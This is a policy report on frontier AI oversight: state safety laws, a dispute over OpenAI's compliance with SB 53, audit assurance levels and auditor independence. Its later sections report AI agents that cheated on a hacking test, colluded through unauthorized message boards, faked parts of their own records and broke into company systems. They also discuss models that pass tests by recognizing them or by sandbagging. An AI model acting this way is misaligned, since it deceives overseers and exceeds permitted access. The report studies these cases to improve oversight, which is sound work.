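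| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2027, but the framework from 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement in stages |
| Safety framework | Public | Public and "in detail" | Public | Part of the voluntary code |
| Model report | Public, by release | Public, by release | Public, by release, with machine-readable summaries | To the AI Office, before marketing |
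| Internal use | Confidential summary, every three months or on the developer's schedule | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Same as New York | Developers must assess risks from development as well as use |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code sets deadlines such as two or five days |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
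| Secrecy | Redactions for trade secrets, security, public safety or legal duties | Same as California | Same as California | Officials must keep submissions confidential |
| Whistleblowers | Safety staff, who can sue | No section | Safety staff, with no right to sue under the Act | The code calls for protection |

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the plan the law requires it to follow.

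The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the plan (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group read the plan as saying that a High rating in cybersecurity required safeguards against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

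OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also wrote that the model's performance in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and testers at CAISI found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges when an outside laboratory tested whether it could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI also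 found no evidence that the model was inclined to sabotage research or copy itself outside the company.

The wording matters because OpenAI would have trouble showing that it had the disputed safeguards. It monitored internal use only after the fact, which by its own account would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal deployment risks.

A court would probably start with the published words, because neither the public nor the state can check what a company privately meant. If a company could decide what a promise meant after releasing a model, the promise would barely constrain it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the documents, said the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Good faith could help OpenAI if the state accused it of misleading the public, since SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the law has no such exception to the duty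 to follow the framework.

The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The office's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns how the company secured and monitored its tests.

### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November 2026, discusses how to carry out laws like SB 53. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the companies' claims. The report calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and notes that some risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented, such as models gaining unauthorized access to outside databases.

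Checking companies' disclosures still needs work. Singer and colleagues want California to get better at evaluating models, make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for fully automated AI research. In their view, the state still has to decide how detailed a framework should be and how to sort incident information. They know the field well but have ties to the parties, since one now works at the California office that receives incident reports and another has joined Anthropic.

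Their recommendations concern the law's design and do not measure how many companies comply. California's first official totals are due on 1 January 2027, when the emergency office must report on incidents and the attorney general on whistleblower complaints. Both reports will be anonymized and aggregated, so they may not reveal which companies complied. New York's first annual report follows in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

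The evidence from individual cases is mixed. After the Hugging Face attack, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that one of the models appeared to have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. He said that at that level, OpenAI must have certain safeguards in place before it can continue development. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed.

In August, OpenAI did apply the Critical level to another model, Astra. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls. A written plan can therefore affect what a company does before release. But OpenAI itself decided when the model had reached the threshold, and no official had to confirm that decision.

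On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law OpenAI had declined to support before the governor signed it. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. The Next Web reports that OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law.

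The request would fill a gap, because SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July attack. But the proposed definition of a serious incident would still exclude some dangerous escapes, such as a model disabling OpenAI's own monitoring without touching anyone else's data. OpenAI's separate request on cybersecurity might require controls against that.

Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. Limiting the new duties to large developers, using SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, would answer most of this objection. OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, and the 2025 definition of an incident was still in force in December.

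### How disclosure can fail

SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague plans. A developer that promises "appropriate measures" can defend almost anything it does, but it risks breaking its promise if it commits to a specific safeguard "before any internal use." New York's legislature addressed this problem in June 2025, in bill text on the State Senate's website that required enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed its protocol. The final law dropped this clause. Restoring it would improve the law with little burden on companies, since they would still choose their own safeguards.

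A company can also loosen its plan. SB 53 gives it 30 days after making a material change to publish the change and the reason for it. A company could drop a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. The state would have to argue that the published plan still applied on 2 March. Legislators could let changes that tighten a plan take effect at once but require companies to announce changes that loosen it at least 30 days in advance. An emergency exception would let a company replace a test that turned out to be useless without waiting 30 days.

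Secrecy claims are harder to police. SB 53 lets a company redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Removing the exact prompt that defeats a safeguard is clearly sensible, but a company could also label an embarrassing test result a trade secret. SB 53 does not give California's Office of Emergency Services a right to see the full text, or require anyone to approve the redaction.

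A drafting error in New York's secrecy rules could cause the opposite problem. The rules exempt internal-use assessments submitted under section 1421 of the Act from public records requests, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422, so a journalist could argue that the exemption does not apply. Another exemption might still protect the documents, but the legislature should correct the reference.

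Officials may also receive reports they cannot assess. If a developer writes that it "evaluated internal use and found the risk low" without giving the test conditions, the results and the model's permissions, an official cannot tell whether the finding is reasonable. SB 53 requires the emergency office to review incident reports but not internal-use summaries. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and makes enforcement depend on news reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois will add a check by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

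### Public and confidential reports

The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published both its framework and the system card. If OpenAI had instead filed them confidentially with a state office, outsiders could not have compared them. Publication also lets competitors learn from an accident and customers avoid a careless company.

Confidential reports are useful when the information is dangerous, since a full account of a break-in could teach criminals how to repeat it. A company may also be more open about a suspected failure if the first draft of its report will not appear in the news. The EU Act relies heavily on confidential reporting. Under *Article 55*, officials must treat the information they receive, including trade secrets, as confidential.

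The drawback is that the public must then trust both the company and the regulator. The federal review of unreleased models has no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. Companies could not even copy the framework during the August briefing.

California's legislature made a similar tradeoff when it replaced public disclosure of internal-use assessments with confidential summaries. The change protected information about unreleased products, but it also withheld assessments of the models the public knows least about. A delayed public summary would preserve more of both confidentiality and transparency. A developer could send the state the full assessment immediately and publish the main findings six months later, leaving out details that would help attackers or thieves.

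Incident reports could follow the same pattern on a shorter schedule. The state and the victim would get technical details within 72 hours. The public would get a short account once the victim had repaired the flaw, or after 90 days if the repair took longer, with an extension if publication would still put people in danger.

### A checklist for safety commitments

Both commitments below are hypothetical. The first is testable:

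> Before any employee uses a model that completes at least 12 of our 15 simulated network attacks, the head of security will sign a record confirming that live monitoring can stop the model. If we cannot run the test, we will treat the model as having completed 12. We will announce any loosening of this rule 30 days before it takes effect.

The second is empty:

> We will apply appropriate safeguards to models with advanced cyber capabilities.

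A testable commitment can still be too weak, for instance if a model that completes eight attacks is already dangerous. The checklist shows only whether an outsider with access to the records could detect a breach of the commitment.

| Question | Testable commitment | Empty commitment |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Completing 12 of 15 simulated attacks | "Advanced" capabilities, with no definition |
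| Who must act? | The head of security | Nobody in particular |
| What must that person do? | Confirm that live monitoring can stop the model | Apply whatever seems "appropriate" |
| When? | Before any employee uses the model | No deadline |
| What evidence would show a breach? | Use of the model without a signed record | None that the company could not dispute |
| What if there is no reliable test? | The safeguard applies anyway | The company decides |
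| How can the company weaken it? | With 30 days' public notice | By reinterpreting "appropriate" |

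## What an auditor must be able to see

Suppose a developer adopts the testable commitment from the checklist, which requires the head of security to sign a record that live monitoring works before anyone uses a model with strong hacking skills. The developer later announces that it followed the rule. If engineers had used the model for a week before anyone signed, the public could not tell from the commitment or the announcement. An auditor could find out by comparing the date on the record with the logs of who used the model, and could also test whether the monitoring works.

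Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication cannot replace this kind of check, because many of the details that matter are confidential for good reasons and require an expert to interpret.

### Testing, compliance and adequacy

The word "audit" covers three jobs. An auditor can test a model, for instance by measuring how many simulated network attacks it completes. An auditor can also check compliance with a plan, which in the example means looking for the signature and the usage logs, or judge whether the plan is adequate by asking whether the rule covers every model dangerous enough to need it.

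A developer may follow a weak plan to the letter, so an audit needs to state each result separately. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show why. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. That was a judgment on the company's argument, and the risk itself could still have been low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which a single verdict of "pass" would have hidden.

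The FRONTIER Act's two tiers reflect this difference, since only the largest developers would need a judgment of adequacy as well as a compliance audit. A compliance auditor mostly needs access to records and staff, while a tester needs access to the model. Someone judging adequacy needs all of these, along with the reasoning behind the company's decisions.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, the auditor mainly has API access, meaning they can send requests to a model and read its answers. Brundage and colleagues estimated the dates and costs in the table in January 2026, and they call the costs very uncertain.

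| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What a favourable finding supports | Feasibility and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Possible already; $300,000 to $600,000 |
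| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, unredacted safety documents, samples of logs, computing records, interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company did what it claimed in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | There are no large hidden training runs, and most concealment would have come to light | Perhaps early 2027; several million dollars a year |
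| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat or knows a hidden flaw in well-studied cryptography | The claim holds even if a rich and determined company is trying to cheat | Perhaps late 2027; several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can reveal mistakes and carelessness, but an auditor needs AAL-3 or AAL-4 to have a good chance of catching a company that lies. Even an honest company can give a misleading impression if the auditor looks at too little of it, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot is well controlled but not see that the company's engineers use a riskier model with far wider permissions. The company might connect the chatbot to a new tool the week after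 the test. Or it might protect its public service well but leave the model's weights on a poorly guarded server. An AAL-2 auditor avoids some of these errors by confirming that the audited model is the one customers use, and by asking staff how they make decisions in practice.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Several of its authors work for organizations that evaluate AI, so they may gain from a larger market for audits. The levels are still useful, because if a law required only "an audit", a company could comply with three weeks of API tests, and the public might assume that someone had searched for hidden models. Legislators should set a minimum level and require the auditor to state the level beside the conclusion.

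Developers have begun to allow deeper access voluntarily. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as an employee. An AAL-3 auditor could examine any decision in the company, which an ordinary employee cannot do. AAL-2, with trials of AAL-3 at the largest developers, therefore looks like the most a law could reasonably demand now.

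### Experiments on access, data and computing power

Companies are most reluctant to open up the inside of a model, which could expose trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an auditor gains from seeing inside. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's work, and varied three resources. The first was access, which began with the model's answer, then added the numerical scores behind it, and then the hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and output. The second was data, measured by the number of queries. The third was computing power, represented by the size of the probe. They ran each combination 64 times.

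| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the auditor | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Amount of data | Between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate | Up to 1,400 queries to each model | Between 100 and 3,000 replies from each model |
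| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Gain from more access | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Score rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | First hidden layer added 0.13, each later one 0.01 or less |
| Gain from more data | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Useful up to about 100 queries | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
| Gain from a larger probe | Error fell by 0.02 to 0.10 | Little beyond the smallest probes | At most 0.035 with 3,000 queries |

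The fairness task asked the probe to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups:

> gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

If a lender's model approves 70% of one group and 55% of the other, the gap is 15 percentage points. An auditor can calculate this gap from the approval decisions alone. An estimate based on only four decisions could be badly wrong, but seeing more decisions would improve it more than seeing the model's internal calculations.

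For the other two tasks, the score is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing scores 0.50 and perfect detection scores 1. In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer is asked about one loan applicant but reports the model's decision on a similar one. The word "approved" looks the same for either applicant, so a probe given only the answers scored about 0.50 however many queries it made. The scores behind the answers added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably keeps traces of the original question that later layers lose. A developer could try to fake the hidden layers too, but inventing many consistent layers is harder than changing one word.

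To study lies, Goyal and colleagues used a public collection of replies from language models told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. On average, a probe with 3,000 replies but no hidden layers scored 0.90. Adding one hidden layer raised the score to 0.98, and a probe with one hidden layer but only 100 replies still scored 0.92. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to spot from the text alone. A legal standard that regulators base on one model could therefore suit another badly.

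The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on new ones. When a model lied by changing its normal answer under pressure, the probes scored 0.49 on Meta's Llama and 0.47 on Mistral's model, no better than guessing. On these lies, access to hidden layers made the probes slightly worse. The probes may have learned to detect when a model has been ordered to lie, which would be little help in catching lies it tells without being ordered to.

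Legislators cannot use these results to set how many queries or layers an audit of a frontier model needs. The classifiers took only five numbers as input, and the language models were far from the frontier. The researchers also knew which replies were lies, which a real auditor would not know. Better methods might get more from the same resources. But the main pattern in the first two tasks has clear reasons that don't depend on the size of the model. If the outputs contain the answer, a company that wants to protect its internals could offer more queries and computing power instead. But more of the same outputs will not help an auditor who suspects that the company is altering them.

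### Models that recognize a test

An auditor tests a model to predict how it will behave in ordinary use. The prediction assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. If the model can tell when it is being tested, a good result could mean that it is safe or that it behaves well only in tests.

Suppose a dangerous model would misbehave in 30% of realistic situations. If it cannot recognize a test, its chance of passing 20 independent tests is:

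> 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008

Twenty passes would then be strong evidence that the model is safer than that. Now suppose the model recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. It misbehaves in only 3% of tests, so its chance of passing all 20 is:

> 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

A dangerous model would now pass more often than not. The auditor would need about 234 tests to get evidence as strong as before, and if the model recognized every test, no number would be enough. Tests of dangerous skills have the same problem, because a model could deliberately do badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging.

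Auditors can make tests more like ordinary work and compare the results with logs of real use. They can also look in the model's reasoning and hidden layers for signs that it recognizes a test, although Goyal and colleagues' results on unfamiliar lies are a reason to be cautious about any detector trained on staged examples. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments in which the developer cannot watch the auditor's tests, since a developer that saw them could train its next model to pass.

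### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents was a kind of audit, on terms the company had agreed to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

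The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, their instructions, what they did and in what order, their reasoning, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. In July, METR had listed what a full investigation of such an incident would need, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes. The table compares that list with what OpenAI provided.

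| Access | METR's proposal | The actual investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only; no queries to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Records | Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts and the main message board; no direct access to OpenAI's data systems |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers in some depth |
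| Training data | Searches for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site |

The investigators still found that most agents seemed to want information about the scoring program more than a copy of the answers, which corrected earlier accounts of the motive. The test's developers estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some agents took risks with their own tasks to help the others. Knowing that the attack was outside their instructions rarely stopped the agents.

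Several of these findings depended on data that arrived late. During the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. On the third visit, it supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The team discovered only after receiving this set that some agents had successfully faked parts of their own records. To check the new set, the team tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors. It found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. The team and its access to models changed little between visits, so most of the improvement came from better records and more time.

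Under these terms, the investigators could not answer the questions that matter most for regulation: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion reached, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the planned repairs would prevent another attack. Their investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, but OpenAI had found agents using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and agents broke further into the company's own systems after 13 July. The team established much of what had happened but could not judge whether OpenAI had followed its safety plan or whether the plan was good enough. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), but METR had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims.

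The investigators also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. The model made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and may have misled the team without anyone noticing.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. METR was free to describe the terms, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted in the report. METR also admitted that its investigators knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

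In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI for bringing in respected researchers but object that the company chose them and decided what they saw. METR praises OpenAI's openness and calls the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable, because OpenAI shared much more than the law required and could have refused to share any of it. A legal right of access would matter most with a less cooperative company, and it would also let investigators write without worrying about being invited back.

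### Access rights in a statute

Legislators could turn this experience into specific rights for auditors. The list below draws on Brundage and colleagues' recommendations and on the gaps in the OpenAI investigation. Each right should extend only as far as the audit requires, so that checking one signed record does not become a search of the whole company.

| Right | What the auditor could demand | What can go wrong without it |
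|---|---|---|
| Documents | Unredacted safety plans, risk assessments, incident reports and records of release decisions | The auditor has to rely on the company's own summary |
| Staff | Private interviews with people the auditor chooses | Written policy may differ from what employees do |
| Logs | Complete logs for a period the auditor sets, stored where the company's models cannot alter them | A selected set may miss most of the activity, as OpenAI's first one did |
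| Models | Every relevant version, including internal models and versions without safeguards, with access to internals where the task needs it | Nobody outside can repeat the behaviour under investigation |
| Time | Enough weeks to plan, test and ask further questions, with an extension if important data arrives late | The team may have to report before it understands the evidence |
| Computing power | Enough to repeat the company's tests and run new ones, with a choice of analysis tools | The auditor may depend on a model that is itself under suspicion |

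These rights need to be backed by a duty to preserve evidence. OpenAI told METR that after the attack it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution against another escape, but it prevented the investigators from finding out whether the model would do the same again, or worse. A law could require a developer to keep the model and its logs after a serious incident, and to let an auditor run the model in a sealed environment.

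The strongest objection to deep access is that auditors can leak secrets or become a target for thieves. Brundage and colleagues would manage these risks much as companies do before a merger, when a small team reads a competitor's confidential files in an isolated "clean room". Auditors could work at the developer's offices or on monitored computers, and would face penalties for misusing what they saw. The model's weights would not have to leave the building. Software can also let an auditor test a model without seeing it, while hiding the tests from the company, but this approach is less mature. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

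A law can protect a company's secrets without giving the company control over the auditor's conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report, relied on a single internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not, and it removed nothing. In the November review, METR had extensive non-public data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material. A statute should follow the November terms. The auditor could also assess the company's own redactions, as METR (2026) did in March after reading the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

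A company may still refuse to give the auditor some information. Brundage and colleagues propose quick independent mediation, and say the auditor should count a refusal without good reason against the company, as is established practice in financial auditing. If the developer with the signed record refused to release its usage logs for the week before the signature, the auditor would report that the developer had failed to show it kept its promise.

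## Who appoints, pays and supervises auditors

An auditor who reports that a developer withheld its logs may lose that developer's business. The six companies in the White House accord have until 31 December to hire their own auditors, and Illinois will require large developers to hire their own every year from 2028.

A company that hires its own auditor usually pays the fee too, and can choose a different auditor next time. Even without a bribe, this can lead the auditor to ask fewer questions, accept a summary in place of a log, or soften a conclusion. A reputation for leniency may even attract clients, because some companies will look for the least demanding auditor.

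The conflict is stronger in frontier AI because there are so few clients. Suppose an audit firm has four, each paying $1 million a year. If one leaves over a harsh report, the firm loses a quarter of its income. A large accounting firm could absorb that loss, though size doesn't guarantee independence. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt.

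### An experiment with pollution auditors

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat worked under the same arrangement. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring highly polluting factories to submit an independent audit every year. Each factory hired an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and smoke, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution board. As safeguards, the court limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same factory and made it possible for a firm to lose its certification for a false report.

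A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories still paid about 24,000 on average for an audit, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the pollution board. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new rules.

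| | Ordinary audits | Experimental audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks |

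Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old rules. At these factories, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. Under the new rules, the share of false readings was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from the rules and not from a better choice of firms.

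Factories under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because factories responded to accurate reports where they expected the board to act on them. When the board's inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit.

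Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonus mattered. They also warn that two years may be too short to reveal problems such as the colleges colluding with the auditors.

### What AI regulators could copy

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, because it doesn't require more experts. Developers could pay a fee into a fund, and an agency could pay the auditors from it at a fixed rate. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic suggests a common industry fund like this, or government money.

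Random assignment works only if there are enough independent auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of its random-assignment experiment, and more of them volunteered than the researchers could use. Suppose only three organizations can judge whether a frontier AI model would help someone make a biological weapon. If one already advises the developer and another has just hired two of the developer's former employees, only one is left to assign. Requiring experts to wait two years before moving between a developer and an auditor would reduce these conflicts of interest, but it would also shrink the pool.

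An AI auditor also needs much longer than a day to understand a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning a client's affairs is costly. An agency could assign an evaluator to a developer for three years. The evaluator would then have time to learn the developer's systems and would not need to please the developer to keep the job.

Repeat checks have to be more frequent when there are few audits. If officials recheck a random 20% of reports and an auditor falsifies n of them, the chance that they recheck at least one false report is:

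> 1 − 0.8ⁿ

If an agency rechecks one in five reports at random, an auditor who falsifies ten factory reports has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked, compared with 36% a year for an AI auditor who writes two false reports a year about its only client. Rechecking half of all reports would raise the AI auditor's chance to 75%, and an agency could probably afford this because there are so few developers.

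The Gujarat results apply least well to questions of judgment. A wastewater reading has a right answer, so the researchers could reward auditors for accurate readings. An AI auditor's test scores, or its finding that a manager signed a record before a launch, can also be rechecked. But two honest experts can disagree about whether a safety plan is adequate. If their pay depended on agreeing, each would have a reason to guess the other's opinion.

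Credit ratings are closer to that kind of judgment, and the conflict of interest appears there too. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

### Licences and annual audits in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would address these problems mainly by licensing some auditors. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July with three sponsors from each party (LegiScan (2026), in *US HB9925*). On 1 September, Representative Lori Trahan urged the committee to take it up, calling current federal oversight "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford (2026), in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

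OpenAI, one of the companies the bill would cover, supports it. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the company endorsed the audit requirement on 15 September, the first time it had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment.

Trahan has since revised the bill. The details below come from the July text, and the revision may change some of them.

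An organization seeking a licence as an independent verification organization (IVO) would apply to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, how it would recommend repairs and how it would keep its methods up to date. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

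The bill leaves the details of independence to regulations on conflicts of interest and funding, due within 180 days of enactment. These will be hard to write, because a strict rule might disqualify an evaluator for accepting free use of a developer's models, as METR did at OpenAI, even though METR could hardly have investigated without them. The regulations could allow free access when an investigation requires it but forbid evaluators to use that access for anything else.

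King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this approach to writing detailed technical standards into law, because the methods can change as the science improves. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, adds that competing verifiers can refine their methods and that the government can remove those whose work fails in practice. Competition could also make verification less strict, since developers choose their verifier and may prefer a lenient one.

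Every large developer also has a separate duty to undergo an annual compliance audit, for which the auditor doesn't need a licence. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The bill doesn't define "financial interest", so lawyers could argue about whether a consulting contract like Arthur Andersen's with Enron would count. The bill should restrict the other services that auditors can sell to developers they audit, as American law has done for accountants since the Enron scandal.

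The ban on results-based fees also doesn't remove the auditor's larger incentive to please the developer, which is the chance of being rehired. An auditor can be paid the same $1 million whatever it finds this year and still lose next year's contract, because the developer can switch auditors every year without giving a reason.

The auditor's report would describe the developer's internal controls, any material departures from the framework, the evidence the auditor examined and the auditor's own conflicts of interest. Within 30 days, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy. The bill is unclear about what officials would see. One clause gives them access on request to the redacted report, while another requires a developer to send the Under Secretary the full text of anything it redacts before publication. The drafters should make clear that the government receives the full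 text, because otherwise a developer could try to hide its worst results from officials by redacting them.

### The adequacy assessment

The very largest developers would also need an IVO's judgment on whether their precautions are adequate, including those for models they use internally.

This duty would not begin until one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the first such licence followed on 1 January 2028, developers could wait until 1 January 2029. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin, so a shortage of experts could leave the biggest companies with only the annual compliance audit. Legislators could avoid this by having government evaluators do the work until private ones were ready.

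An IVO would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so that officials would not depend on the company to pass it on. The report must describe any limits on the IVO's access, and its lead assessor must certify that it leaves out nothing material. For a report delivered on 1 June, the next steps would be:

| Deadline | Step |
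|---|---|
| 15 June | The developer tells the IVO in writing how it will respond to the recommended repairs |
| 22 June, if the developer replies on the last day | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate |
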